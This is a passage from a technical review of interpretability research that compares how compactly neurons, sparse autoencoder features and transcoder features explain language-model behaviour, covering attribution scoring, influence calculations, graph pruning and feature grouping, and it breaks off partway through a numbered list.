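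Interactions between units may be another reason. In the earlier example of $\max(a, b)$, even exact single-unit scores are zero. Scores that must add up to the output have to credit at least one of the two units, and either unit alone is a faithful circuit. RelP, which conserves credit, may therefore be better for finding circuits than a method that accurately estimates each unit's own effect.

The advantage doesn't extend to every kind of unit. Arora and colleagues ran RelP on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, using edges between heads and MLP blocks in Llama 3.1 8B as the units. RelP's average CMD, the benchmark's measure of distance between a circuit and the full model, was 0.08. Plain attribution patching also scored 0.08, and the best version of integrated gradients scored 0.10.

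### Two hundred neurons and all of attention

The 200 neurons don't reproduce the behaviour by themselves. All 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B keep running in the test, so they can still read the prompt and move information between positions. Arora and colleagues don't say this outright, but it follows from their definition of ablation, which replaces only the kind of unit under study and recomputes everything else.

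The result confirms this reading. In "The secretaries near the cars", the model predicts the verb at "cars", and only attention can carry the information that "secretaries" is plural to that position. If the test had fixed every attention output at its average, no set of MLP neurons could have recovered the right verb, either here or in sentences where a relative clause separates the subject from the verb. Those two of the four sentence types would have scored about zero, so the average over all four could not have been close to 1.

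So 200 is the size of the MLP part of the circuit. Leaving attention running also changes the baseline for faithfulness. With every MLP neuron set to its average, attention can still carry some information about the subject from the token embedding to the output, and faithfulness measures only what the neurons add to that. If attention alone reached a third of the intact model's metric, the 200 neurons would have to restore the other two thirds.

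Leaving attention unablated doesn't bias the comparison between neurons and SAE features on MLP outputs, because attention isn't ablated in either case. But it does mean that the 200 neurons in Llama can't be compared with the 100 features in Pythia-70M. Marks and colleagues also ablated units in the attention outputs and the residual stream, so information about the subject had to pass through the units they kept in every layer from layer 2 upwards.

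### Other models and single prompts

Arora and colleagues also tested Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the 2B model, neurons again gave circuits about 100 times smaller than output coordinates did. Neurons came close to SAE features in both models, and using a larger SAE dictionary for the 2B model made little difference. They describe Gemma's neurons as competitive with SAE features, a weaker claim than the equality they claim for Llama.

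A second check scored units without the altered prompts. Real text often has no matching sentence that differs only in the subject's number, so Arora and colleagues measured each activation from zero instead. This makes it harder to choose units. For example, a neuron with an activation of 10 on every prompt and a gradient of 0.1 gets a score of 1, but replacing its activation with the average changes nothing. In this test, neurons gave considerably smaller circuits than any other kind of unit, including SAE features. They also gave the smallest circuits when the test replaced ablated activations with zero. The model and its dictionaries were the same as before, so whether features or neurons give smaller circuits depends partly on the baseline for scoring.

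For single prompts, Arora and colleagues traced how the instruction-tuned Llama model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of the total of the five highest logits, except 12 that were active in every dataset. One prompt gave 257 neurons, and they picked out by hand 23 that had meaningful descriptions. The scores of all 257 add up to at least 129% of the total, which is possible because the same credit can pass through several neurons in turn and be counted for each. The scores therefore aren't separate shares of the output, and n90 would not show how many neurons supply 90% of it.

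Even so, changing the activation of a single neuron, neuron 8079 in layer 23, switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. But Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily, so matching features on size doesn't make neurons as easy to understand. In Marks and colleagues' study, crowdworkers rated features as significantly more interpretable than output coordinates.

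### Where the tenfold gap comes from

Li and Subramani used the same two-step rule as for heads and blocks. They kept the top-scoring $K$% of units for each example, then included a unit in the task's circuit if it was kept in at least $P$% of examples. Their main comparison uses $K = 10$ and $P = 50$.

For Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani compared MLP neurons with features from Gemma Scope, another public collection of dictionaries. The average task circuit had 226 features or 2,242 neurons, but the two percentages applied to pools of very different sizes. A feature gets a score only if its activation differs between the original and altered prompts, and most features are inactive on both. They took 10% of the scored features, not 10% of the dictionary.

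| | SAE features | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Total in the model | 425,984 | 239,616 |
| Pool for each example | 10,700–31,100 | 239,616 |
| Top 10% for each example | 1,070–3,110 | 23,962 |
| Average task circuit | 226 | 2,242 |
| Task circuit as a share of the pool | 0.7–2.1% | 0.9% |

The neuron pool is 8 to 22 times as large as the feature pool, so each example's circuit has 8 to 22 times as many neurons as features before anyone checks what the units do. The final ratio of neurons to features, 10, is within this range, and the two circuits are about the same size as a share of their pools.

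Taking ten percent of the whole dictionary, another reasonable rule, would have removed most of the gap. That is 42,598 features, more than the number with scores, so each example's circuit would have contained all 10,700 to 31,100 scored features, about half to 1.3 times as many as the 23,962 neurons. The ratio also depends on $K$, rising from 8 at $K = 1$ to 19 at $K = 30$, but it stays between 9 and 11 as $P$ goes from 50 to 95.

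Li and Subramani's case for features depends on the smaller feature circuits doing similar damage to the neuron circuits when ablated. They define necessity as the extra accuracy lost when they ablate the circuit instead of a random set of the same size, as a fraction of the intact model's accuracy. On addition, a multiple-choice task about colours and two sets of science questions, necessity was 0.57 to 0.75 for features and 0.61 to 1.03 for neurons. Feature and neuron circuits were also about equally specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit removed more of the baseline accuracy than ablating another task's circuit, by 28.3 percentage points for features and 29.7 for neurons.

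Ablating either kind of circuit removed all of the accuracy on addition, but this doesn't show that the task needs all 2,242 neurons. Once accuracy has reached zero, ablating more neurons can't lower it, so a few hundred might have had the same effect. Li and Subramani compare the two kinds of circuit at the same $K$. Comparing circuits with equal numbers of units would be fairer. At $K = 1$, each example's neuron circuit has 2,396 neurons, about as many units as the feature circuits have at $K = 10$.

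Li and Subramani also chose the random sets differently for features and neurons. They drew random features only from those that had a score on at least one example, which leaves out features that never mattered on the task's prompts, while random neurons came from everywhere outside the circuit. Ablating the feature circuit removed all of the accuracy on addition, but its necessity was at most 0.75, so ablating the random features must have removed at least a quarter of the accuracy. Necessity therefore compares features with a harsher baseline, and the scores may understate their effect relative to neurons.

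The averages of 226 and 2,242 also include circuits whose ablation had almost no effect. On indirect object identification, ablating the circuit of 256 features left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top 10% of features lowered the log probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats, which divides its probability by at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples. The rule for $P$ had therefore removed the units that affected the answer. Necessity was also close to zero for Boolean logic, where the model performed at about chance level before ablation.

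Finally, the features and neurons came from different parts of the model. The features describe the residual stream after each layer, which contains everything that attention, the MLPs and the token embedding have added so far. Ablating one feature can remove information that came from all three, while ablating an MLP neuron removes only what that neuron added. This favours features when the test measures the damage caused by ablation. But the same information can appear as separate features in up to 26 dictionaries, one for each layer, which raises the feature count.

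### What the results have in common

The studies differ in so many ways that no single factor can account for their results.

| | Marks and colleagues | Arora and colleagues | Li and Subramani |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-70M | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma-2-2B |
| Task | subject-verb agreement | subject-verb agreement | six tasks, including addition and science questions |
| "Neurons" | output coordinates | MLP activations | MLP activations |
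| Features | attention, MLP and residual stream | each site separately | residual stream |
| Scoring | integrated gradients | integrated gradients, RelP | mainly integrated gradients |
| Selection | score threshold | highest average scores | top 10% in at least half of the examples |
| Main test | keep the circuit | keep the circuit | ablate the circuit |
| Neurons per feature | at least 15 | about 1 with RelP | about 10 |

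In both studies that tested output coordinates, circuits made of them were much larger than circuits made of features, and the difference held across three model families. True MLP neurons did about as well as features on the functional tests. The disagreement is therefore about how many true neurons it takes to match a given number of features.

Model size and dictionary quality could explain some of the difference, but no study varied either one alone. Differences between the tasks probably matter more. Agreement sentences share a template and depend on a single distinction, so the same neurons can serve every example. Addition problems and science questions vary much more, and few of the neurons in one example's circuit recur across the task.

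The selection rules treat this variation differently. Suppose one neuron scores 10 on a tenth of the examples and 0 on the rest, while another scores 0.5 on every example. Arora and colleagues' method would rank the first neuron higher because its average is 1, compared with 0.5 for the second. Li and Subramani's rule with $P = 50$ would exclude the first neuron, and would include the second if 0.5 was enough to put it in the top 10%. Li and Subramani also add up each unit's scores over token positions, so a neuron counts once per prompt, whereas the agreement studies count it separately at each position.

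The scoring method affects which units Li and Subramani's circuits contain more than how well the circuits work. Averaged over five models, neuron circuits from integrated gradients had a necessity of 0.49 and those from RelP 0.50. But except on addition, at most 30% of the neurons chosen by at least one method were chosen by both. Quite different sets of neurons can evidently have similar necessity, so the size of any one set is weak evidence of how small such a set can be.

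Better searches could also shrink the feature circuits. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes a method that, instead of ranking features by score, optimizes a mask that switches them on or off to find the smallest set that maintains performance. Because the method tests features together, it can account for interactions that separate scores miss. The paper reports smaller circuits than earlier methods found, on tasks that include subject-verb agreement. None of the three comparisons of features and neurons used this kind of search. Running it on MLP neurons and on features of the same MLP outputs would give a much better estimate of which needs fewer units.

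## Do transcoder features give fewer and shorter routes?

SAE features describe activations at particular points, so a circuit built from them still contains the model's own MLPs, with thousands of neurons between a feature before an MLP and a feature after it. A transcoder replaces the MLP, so features in different layers connect directly. Ameisen and colleagues found that routes from an input token to the output averaged 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones. But a cross-layer transcoder can represent several of the model's steps as one, so a short route in the graph may correspond to a long one in the model.

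### How a transcoder replaces an MLP

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train a separate transcoder for each MLP. From the MLP's input $x$ it computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how active it is, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activity. Training minimizes

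$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term rewards imitating the MLP, and the second penalizes activity, so that few features are active on any token.

At a single token position, the direct effect of transcoder feature $i$ on a feature $j$ in a later layer is $z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$, where $z_i$ is the activation of $i$, $d_i$ is its decoder vector, and $e_j$ is the encoder vector of $j$. If $z_i$ is 3 and the dot product is 0.5, feature $i$ adds 1.5 to the input of feature $j$. The dot product is the same for every prompt. SAE features on either side of an MLP have no such fixed connection, because the effect of one on the other through the MLP depends on the input.

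In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but has a separate decoder for each MLP output from that layer onwards. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ therefore adds up contributions from features in all layers up to $\ell$:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ contains the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell'$. Per-layer transcoders are the special case in which every decoder to a later layer is zero.

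Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders of both kinds on an 18-layer research model. Their largest cross-layer transcoder has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. When they replaced all the MLPs with it, the new model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

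### Linear effects on a single prompt

A replacement that disagrees with the model half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular output, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model, store its activations, and replace the MLPs with transcoder features. An error node at each layer and position adds the difference between the original MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction. As in RelP, the attention weights and normalization divisors stay at their stored values.

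The local model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. With fixed attention weights, a head's output is a linear function of its inputs, and normalization with a fixed divisor only rescales its input. The only nonlinear steps left are the features' activation functions. The input to each feature is therefore a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and each contribution is an edge in the graph.

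An edge from a cross-layer feature combines everything the feature writes between its own layer and the layer where the target reads. An edge also includes paths through attention heads, so the graph shows a single edge even if three heads in turn carry the signal to another token position. Dunefsky and colleagues include attention heads as nodes, so the same signal would take several steps in their circuits. The averages of 2.3 and 3.7 leave out these attention steps.

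### Influence as a backward walk

Ameisen and colleagues score each node by its influence on the output through all routes. They calculate this as follows:

1. Replace each edge weight with its absolute value.
2. Divide the edges into each node by their sum, so that the node's inputs add up to 1. The results form a matrix $A$ with a row for each target and a column for each source.
3. Add up the routes of every length:

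$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The strength of a route is the product of its edges. Each entry of $B$ is the total strength of all routes between two nodes. The series ends because the graph has no loops. If the graph includes several possible output tokens, a node's influence is the average of its entries in their rows, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. (The pseudocode in the paper multiplies $B$ by these weights on the wrong side, which would give every node a score of zero.)

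The matrix is easier to understand as a random walk backwards from the output. At each node, the walk moves to one of the inputs with a probability equal to that input's share. It stops at a token or an error node, since neither has inputs. The entry $(A^k)_{ts}$ is the probability that a walk from $t$ is at $s$ after $k$ steps. The walk can't return to a node, so $B_{ts}$ is the probability that it visits $s$ at all. Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of nodes visited after the start, which equals the expected number of steps:

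$$\sum_s B_{ts} = \text{mean walk length from } t$$

Take a graph with one token, one feature and one output. The token contributes 2 to the feature, the feature contributes 3 to the output, and the token also contributes −1 directly to the output. After the first two steps of the calculation, the feature gets all its input from the token, while the output gets 3/4 from the feature and 1/4 from the token. With rows and columns in the order token, feature, output,

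$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac14 & \tfrac34 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & \tfrac34 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The last row of $B$ gives the token an influence of 1 and the feature an influence of 0.75, for a total of 1.75. A quarter of the walks have one step and three quarters have two, so the mean length is also 1.75.

If we replace the feature with two features in a chain, where the second only passes on what it gets from the first, each has an influence of 0.75 and the total rises to 2.5. The features' combined influence doubles because a route counts once for every node on it, even though three quarters of the walks still take the same route through the graph.

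If we divide influence scores by their total and calculate n90, units that form long chains will therefore look more spread out than units that form short ones, even if they carry the same signal. Because the signs are dropped, the token's direct edge in the example also gets a quarter of the influence, even though it lowers the output. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, which would mean that every walk in the three-node graph had two steps.

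### What the path lengths measure

For path length, Ameisen and colleagues count only the walks that end at a token. Routes averaging 2.3 steps pass through 1.3 features on average between the token and the output, while routes averaging 3.7 steps pass through 2.7, about twice as many.

They give these averages beside links to the graphs of a single prompt, an analogy about capital cities, so the averages may describe only that prompt. They also plot path lengths averaged over a set of ordinary text prompts and call the reduction in path length one of the most important advantages of cross-layer transcoders.

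Leaving out walks that end at error nodes probably makes the difference look smaller. A long walk has more chances to end at an error node, so the walks that reach a token are shorter than average. This affects per-layer transcoders more because their routes are longer and more of their walks end there.

The two kinds of transcoder had the same number of features, but in a model with L layers, a cross-layer transcoder has about L/2 times as many decoder weights. In a joint review by five organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared the two in GPT-2 small with roughly equal parameter counts, which made the cross-layer version a quarter as wide as the per-layer one. At the levels of sparsity that matter in practice, the cross-layer version still traced more of the influence back to tokens, although they describe the per-layer results as not dramatically worse. The extra parameters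 therefore don't explain the whole advantage on that measure. The review doesn't make the same comparison for path length.

### How much pruning removes

A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues limit the size of theirs by working backwards from one feature and keeping only the strongest contributions at each step. This can lose a node whose influence is spread over many weak routes. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by calculating every node's influence before removing any. They keep the highest-ranked nodes that make up 80% of the total influence, then score the remaining edges and keep those that make up 98% of the total score. An edge's score is its share of the target's input multiplied by the target's influence. This product is the probability that a walk uses that edge.

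With these settings, the number of nodes typically falls about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. Most of the drop in edges follows from the drop in nodes. As with heads and blocks, if connections were spread evenly, keeping a tenth of the nodes would leave about a hundredth of the edges, so removing weak edges would only need to account for the remaining factor of five.

For one prompt about an acronym, the pruned graph has 27 nodes at a threshold of 70%, 55 at 80%, 137 at 90% and 236 at 95%, so the n90 for influence is about 137. The graph more than quadruples in size between 80% and 95%. The size of a pruned graph therefore depends heavily on the threshold, which Ameisen and colleagues admit is arbitrary.

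The threshold is also a percentage of node visits, not of routes, and a route stays whole only if all its features survive pruning. If each feature independently had a 90% chance of surviving, a route with one feature would stay whole 90% of the time, but a route with seven features would stay whole only 48% of the time. Shorter routes therefore make it easier to prune a graph without breaking the chain of causes that a researcher wants to follow.

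Training a sparser transcoder can also make the graph sparser. Lindsey and colleagues varied both transcoder sparsity and the amount of pruning in GPT-2 small. They recommend training with 5 to 10 times the desired number of active features, then pruning the excess. Comparing transcoders only by how many features are active before pruning can therefore favour the wrong one.

### The neuron baseline

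Ameisen and colleagues also built graphs from neurons, after setting every activation below a threshold to zero. They chose the threshold so that the remaining activations were about as interpretable, by automated scores, as the features of their smallest transcoders. Both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than these neurons in reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability. The paper plots the neurons' path lengths but doesn't give an average.

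Thresholding can remove a large part of the computation. Suppose ten neurons above the threshold contribute 1 each to an output, and 1,000 below it contribute 0.02 each. Thresholding then leaves 20 of the total of 30 unattributed to any neuron. In a graph, that part becomes error, and any walk that reaches it stops. Poor results may therefore come from the threshold rather than from the use of neurons.

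Arora and colleagues object that nobody had run the simplest comparison, which keeps the tracing method but replaces the cross-layer transcoder with plain neurons. The resulting graph would need no error nodes for the MLPs, because the neurons reproduce each MLP exactly. In an MLP where each neuron applies a ReLU to one weighted sum of its inputs, the neuron already has an encoder and a decoder, so the same equations apply. Gated MLPs, which multiply two such sums, need an extra rule such as the one in RelP.

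One reason to avoid the experiment is the amount of computation, since tracing the full graph takes a backward pass for each active node. For a prompt of 20 tokens, the neurons of GPT-2 small make about 737,000 nodes. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports a cross-layer transcoder for the same model with 79 active features per token, or about 1,600 for the prompt. Features therefore give far fewer nodes before pruning, but the difference after pruning could be much smaller, because most of the neurons may have almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues describe a method that starts at the output and traces back only from the most influential nodes found so far, which would make the neuron graph practical to compute.

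A fair test would compare unthresholded neurons, per-layer transcoders and cross-layer transcoders on the same model and prompts. It would apply the same influence calculation to all three and prune each graph until it explains the same share of the output. It would then measure the number of nodes left, the length of the routes, and how well the influence scores predict the effect of ablating nodes in the original model.

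Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, made part of this comparison on recent open models. They kept the neurons with the largest activations, counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, and used RelP to draw the graphs. With 10 to 100 active units, the Gemma Scope transcoders traced more influence back to tokens than the neurons did, but another type of transcoder didn't. They measured how much influence the graphs explain, so they didn't show which units give shorter routes.

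They also found that many transcoder features are close copies of neurons, with encoder and decoder vectors that point in nearly the same directions as the neurons' weights. In the last third of the layers, these copies made up at least 40% of the nodes in the graphs for every transcoder but one. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a copy was typically active about a third as often as its neuron. In late layers, part of the reduction in nodes may therefore come from features that behave like neurons with a learned threshold.

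### Does the model take the short routes?

Ameisen and colleagues use the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" to show how a cross-layer transcoder shortens a route. The per-layer graph contains a path of length 7 consisting only of features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer graph replaces these with features in layer 1 that write directly to the later layers.

In the 18-layer model, the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and each layer divides its input by a measure of the stream's size. An early signal therefore fades relative to the rest of the stream unless later layers amplify it. Per-layer transcoders need a new feature for each amplification, while a cross-layer transcoder can cover them all with one feature.

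This also reduces the number of routes. Suppose seven features lie in successive layers, the token feeds all of them and the output, and each feature feeds every later feature and the output. A route can pass through or skip each feature, so there are $2^7 = 128$ routes, compared with 2 when there is only one feature.

But the per-layer graph also shows the Copenhagen features activating a feature for Denmark, and the two groups then strengthening each other in turn, which the cross-layer graph leaves out. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model works this way, the cross-layer graph is wrong about the mechanism.

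The training loss for cross-layer transcoders favours a shorter description over an equally accurate longer one. Its sparsity penalty for a feature is proportional to $\tanh(c\,\lVert W\rVert\,a)$, where $W$ is the feature's concatenated decoder vectors, $a$ is its activation and $c$ is a constant. Suppose two layers each write a signal of size 1, and $c$ is 1. Two separate features with an activation of 1 have a combined penalty of 2 × tanh(1), or 1.52. A single feature that writes to both layers with the same activation has a decoder of length $\sqrt2$ and a penalty of tanh(1.41), or 0.89. The loss therefore rewards merging the two steps, whether or not the second layer depends on the first.

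*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests the faithfulness of cross-layer transcoders in a toy model that computes Boolean functions by a known mechanism. The transcoder could replace a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same behaviour. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes implied sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. The toy model shows that a transcoder can misrepresent a circuit in this way, but not how often this happens in a language model.

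Shabalin and Piotrowski found a related pattern in two open cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature used its decoders to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections don't match the model's computation. But a feature that correctly summarized neurons in several layers might not resemble any one of them either.

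The per-layer graph doesn't reliably show the model's mechanism either. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how small changes in the input affect an MLP and its transcoder in Gemma 3 4B. The cosine similarity between the two patterns of change was only about 0.3, and almost all of it came from the features that copy neurons. A toy problem on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread shows that a transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output by a different mechanism.

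Interventions can help decide between the two graphs, but the usual test of a cross-layer feature can't settle the question. Ameisen and colleagues change the feature's activation, calculate the new MLP outputs for a range of layers, and hold those outputs fixed while the model runs. For the Copenhagen feature, the test would write the changed signal into every layer in the range, so it can't show whether the later layers would have changed on their own.

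A better test would change the Copenhagen signal only in layer 1 and let all later layers recompute. If the MLPs in those layers then contributed less to the Copenhagen signal, the chain would be real. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used a similar idea to test a longer route in Qwen-3 models. Before the model writes "an accountant", features for "accountant" are already active, and they seem to influence the article through other features that promote "a" or "an". Changing the "accountant" features affected the choice of article much less when all other features were held fixed than when they could respond, so the intermediate step matters.

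Broader tests don't clearly favour either kind of transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues applied the same perturbations to the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the resulting changes. The directions of the changes agreed about equally well for per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. Per-layer transcoders had the smaller error one layer later, but their errors grew slightly faster over several layers. Influence in the cross-layer graphs predicted the effects of ablating one feature on another fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72 over 20 prompts. The graphs are therefore useful for finding features that affect each other, but less reliable for counting the steps between them.

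Goodfire's replication shows the same limitation on a task with a known mechanism. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 11. Earlier work had found neurons that compare the possible answers with the starting year. The transcoder also had features that promote larger numbers, but some of the strongest barely depended on the starting year and could promote 62 when that year ended in 90. Others worked only for a narrow range of starting years. Goodfire built the graph from a single prompt, which may have favoured features that suit 11.

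### What frozen attention leaves out

Some routes look short because the graph leaves out part of the mechanism. Suppose a head attends to a token that would contribute 2 to the output at full attention, and an earlier feature raises the attention weight from 0.1 to 0.9. The feature has increased the output by 1.6. With attention frozen at 0.9, the graph assigns a contribution of 1.8 to the token and none to the feature for directing attention there.

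Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally" because an attention head attends to what followed "Aunt" earlier. The graph links the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction but omits the role of "Aunt". They had the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter in the list of options, but didn't show how the model identified option B as correct. Further experiments pointed to three features that mark correct answers and seem to guide attention.

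Freezing attention affects graphs built from neurons and from both kinds of transcoder, so it doesn't explain why cross-layer routes are shorter than per-layer ones. But it can cause averages such as 2.3 steps to understate the length of the real mechanism. The intervention tests by Ameisen and colleagues don't reveal this, because they also hold attention fixed.

To include these effects, a graph would have to explain the attention weights. Each weight depends on the product of a query from the current position and a key from the earlier one, so the natural unit is a pair of features, one at each position. With 88 active features per token, two positions form 7,744 pairs for every head. Lindsey and colleagues mention a proposed extension of attribution graphs that accounts for attention, but at the time of their review nobody had reproduced it on open models.

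## Does a larger dictionary spread influence, and does grouping features undo it?

A cross-layer transcoder can merge similar features from successive layers, yet still contain many features for what a person would call one concept. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, features became less general as the transcoder grew. In Gemma-2-2B, quadrupling dictionary size barely changed how often the same features recurred across a task. Researchers often group surplus features, but grouping lowers the number of units even when the grouped features have nothing in common, so a short list of groups is not by itself evidence of concentration.

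### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting happens when a larger dictionary has several narrow features for something that a smaller dictionary covers with one. Ameisen and colleagues looked for it among the features that make a model output a particular word. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and searched for a feature that was active on all twelve, as a general feature for saying "during" would be. They found none. Each feature was active on only some of the prompts and may stand for a different kind of context in which "during" comes next. Features also seemed less general in larger transcoders.

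In feature absorption, a specific feature gets credit that would otherwise go to a general one. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities that stays inactive on New York and Los Angeles.

Sparsity penalties encourage a dictionary to use one combined feature in place of two separate ones. Suppose the model represents New York with two directions at right angles, each of length 1, one shared by all US cities and one for New York alone. Two separate features, each with an activation of 1, add 2 to a penalty on total activation. A single New York feature that points along the sum of the two directions adds only 1.41.

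On a prompt about New York, absorption replaces two active features with one, which makes attribution look more concentrated. Across prompts about many cities, the general feature no longer covers every case, so a circuit for the whole set has to include the features for the exceptions too.

### How the count changes on one prompt

A larger dictionary can also capture influence that a smaller one leaves in the error term. The table shows, for an invented example, how many features it takes to explain 75% of total influence, where the total includes the influence left in the error term.

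| Dictionary | Shares of the features | Error | Features needed for 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.5, 0.2 and ten of 0.01 | 0.20 | 7 |
| Larger, with one feature recovered from the error | 0.5, 0.2, 0.15 and ten of 0.01 | 0.05 | 3 |
| Larger, and the top feature also splits into ten | 0.2, 0.15, ten of 0.05 and ten of 0.01 | 0.05 | 10 |

Recovering influence from the error lowers the count from 7 to 3, because one new feature replaces five weak ones. Feature splitting then raises it to 10. Overall, the count can rise or fall, depending on how much influence is recovered and how much splitting occurs.

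This also depends on whether the error node counts as a unit. If it does, taking a feature out of the error node is a refinement and so can't lower n90. In the example, n90 rises from 3 to 4 before any feature has split.

The last row assumes that all ten narrow features are active on the same prompt. If only one is active on each prompt, as might happen if each feature is specific to a context, it keeps the whole share of 0.5 and the count stays at 3. When Ameisen and colleagues enlarged the transcoder, the average number of active features per token stayed about the same in the 18-layer research model and fell in Haiku. But for Haiku they also raised the sparsity penalty with size, because the number of active features would otherwise have grown. Differences between dictionaries of different sizes therefore partly reflect different penalties.

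### Small on each prompt, large over a task

When different prompts activate different narrow features for the same concept, the size of a task's circuit depends heavily on how we combine the prompts. Suppose a task uses 20 concepts, each with six narrow features, and each of twelve prompts activates one randomly chosen feature per concept. Each prompt's circuit then has 20 features. On average, about 107 features are active on at least one prompt, but only about one is active on at least half of them. If each concept had one feature instead of six, all three counts would be 20.

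Li and Subramani's rule, which keeps units found in at least half of the examples, would therefore produce a tiny circuit for this task. Its size would reflect variation between prompts, not concentration. Similarly, in indirect object identification, the features shared by most examples made no difference to accuracy.

Li and Subramani tested whether a wider dictionary makes this worse. They measured reuse, the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. Splitting features should lower reuse, because narrower features recur less often. With dictionaries of about 16,000 features per layer, reuse was highest for addition (41%), the multiple-choice task about colours (29%) and indirect object identification (22%).

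They then repeated the measurement with about 65,000 features per layer, or 1.7 million in total, roughly seven times the number of MLP neurons. Feature reuse stayed the same for the colour task and indirect object identification and fell slightly for addition. It also remained higher than neuron reuse, which was 4% on addition.

They also recomputed necessity, their measure of the damage from ablating a circuit, but draw no conclusion about how width affects it. Even an unchanged value would be hard to interpret, because widening the dictionary should have two effects that could cancel. Their ablations hold the reconstruction error at its original value, so information in the error survives. A wider dictionary should move some of that information into features, where ablation can remove it, but feature splitting should push other features out of the task's circuit.

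The reuse result doesn't contradict the "during" test. The dictionaries in the reuse test differed only fourfold in size, while the transcoders for Haiku varied a hundredfold, from 300,000 to 30 million features. Indirect-object sentences and addition problems also follow fixed templates, so a context-specific feature is unlikely to drop out. A better test of splitting would put the same task in many different contexts and vary dictionary size over a much larger range.

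### Treating a group of features as one unit

To make graphs readable, Ameisen and colleagues merge related features into supernodes, which they treat as single units. One of their prompts asks for the acronym of a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group". Three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, and all three features increase the activation of the same later features, so they form one supernode.

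The grouping depends on the prompt. In a prompt about Michael Jordan, for example, the group for his name includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". The researchers choose the features in each group by hand, looking for ones that activate each other and affect later nodes in the same direction. They also tried clustering features automatically by their decoder vectors or their connections, but found that no single method could produce all the groups they needed.

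In the local replacement model, the contributions to a feature's input add up. An edge from group $S$ to group $T$ can therefore be the sum of the edges between their members:

$$E_{S\to T} = \sum_{s\in S}\sum_{t\in T} a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

If the three "Digital" features contribute 2, 1 and 0.5 to a later feature, the edge from the group is their sum, 3.5. Contributions of 2 and −2 would give an edge of zero and hide both effects, which is a good reason to put features with opposite effects in separate groups.

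For influence, each target also needs a weight:

$$F_{S\to T} = \sum_{t\in T} I_t \sum_{s\in S} A_{ts}$$

Here $I_t$ is the influence of node $t$, which is 1 for the output, and $A_{ts}$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes from $s$. The quantity $F_{S\to T}$ is the expected number of steps the backward walk takes from $T$ into $S$. Summing this over all targets $T$ outside $S$ gives the influence of group $S$.

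Leaving out the edges inside the group removes the double counting in chains. The two chained features in the earlier example had a combined influence of 1.5. The edge between them accounts for half of this, so the group has an influence of 0.75, the same as a single feature would have in their place.

Grouping can also create loops. If a Copenhagen feature activates a Denmark feature, which activates a later Copenhagen feature, the Copenhagen and Denmark groups have edges in both directions. A backward walk can then enter the Copenhagen group twice, and the grouped graph no longer shows the order of the steps.

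### Grouping without a person

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group the features of a public cross-layer transcoder for Gemma-2-2B. A graph for a short factual prompt typically has 600 to 5,000 features. Keeping only those that account for 95% of the influence usually leaves 200 to 700 before grouping.

Their program then works in four steps:

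1. A language model writes four or five variations on the prompt, each about one of its concepts.
2. The program records the token on which each feature is most active in every variation.
3. Fixed rules give the feature a role, such as detecting "Texas" or promoting "Austin" as the next word.
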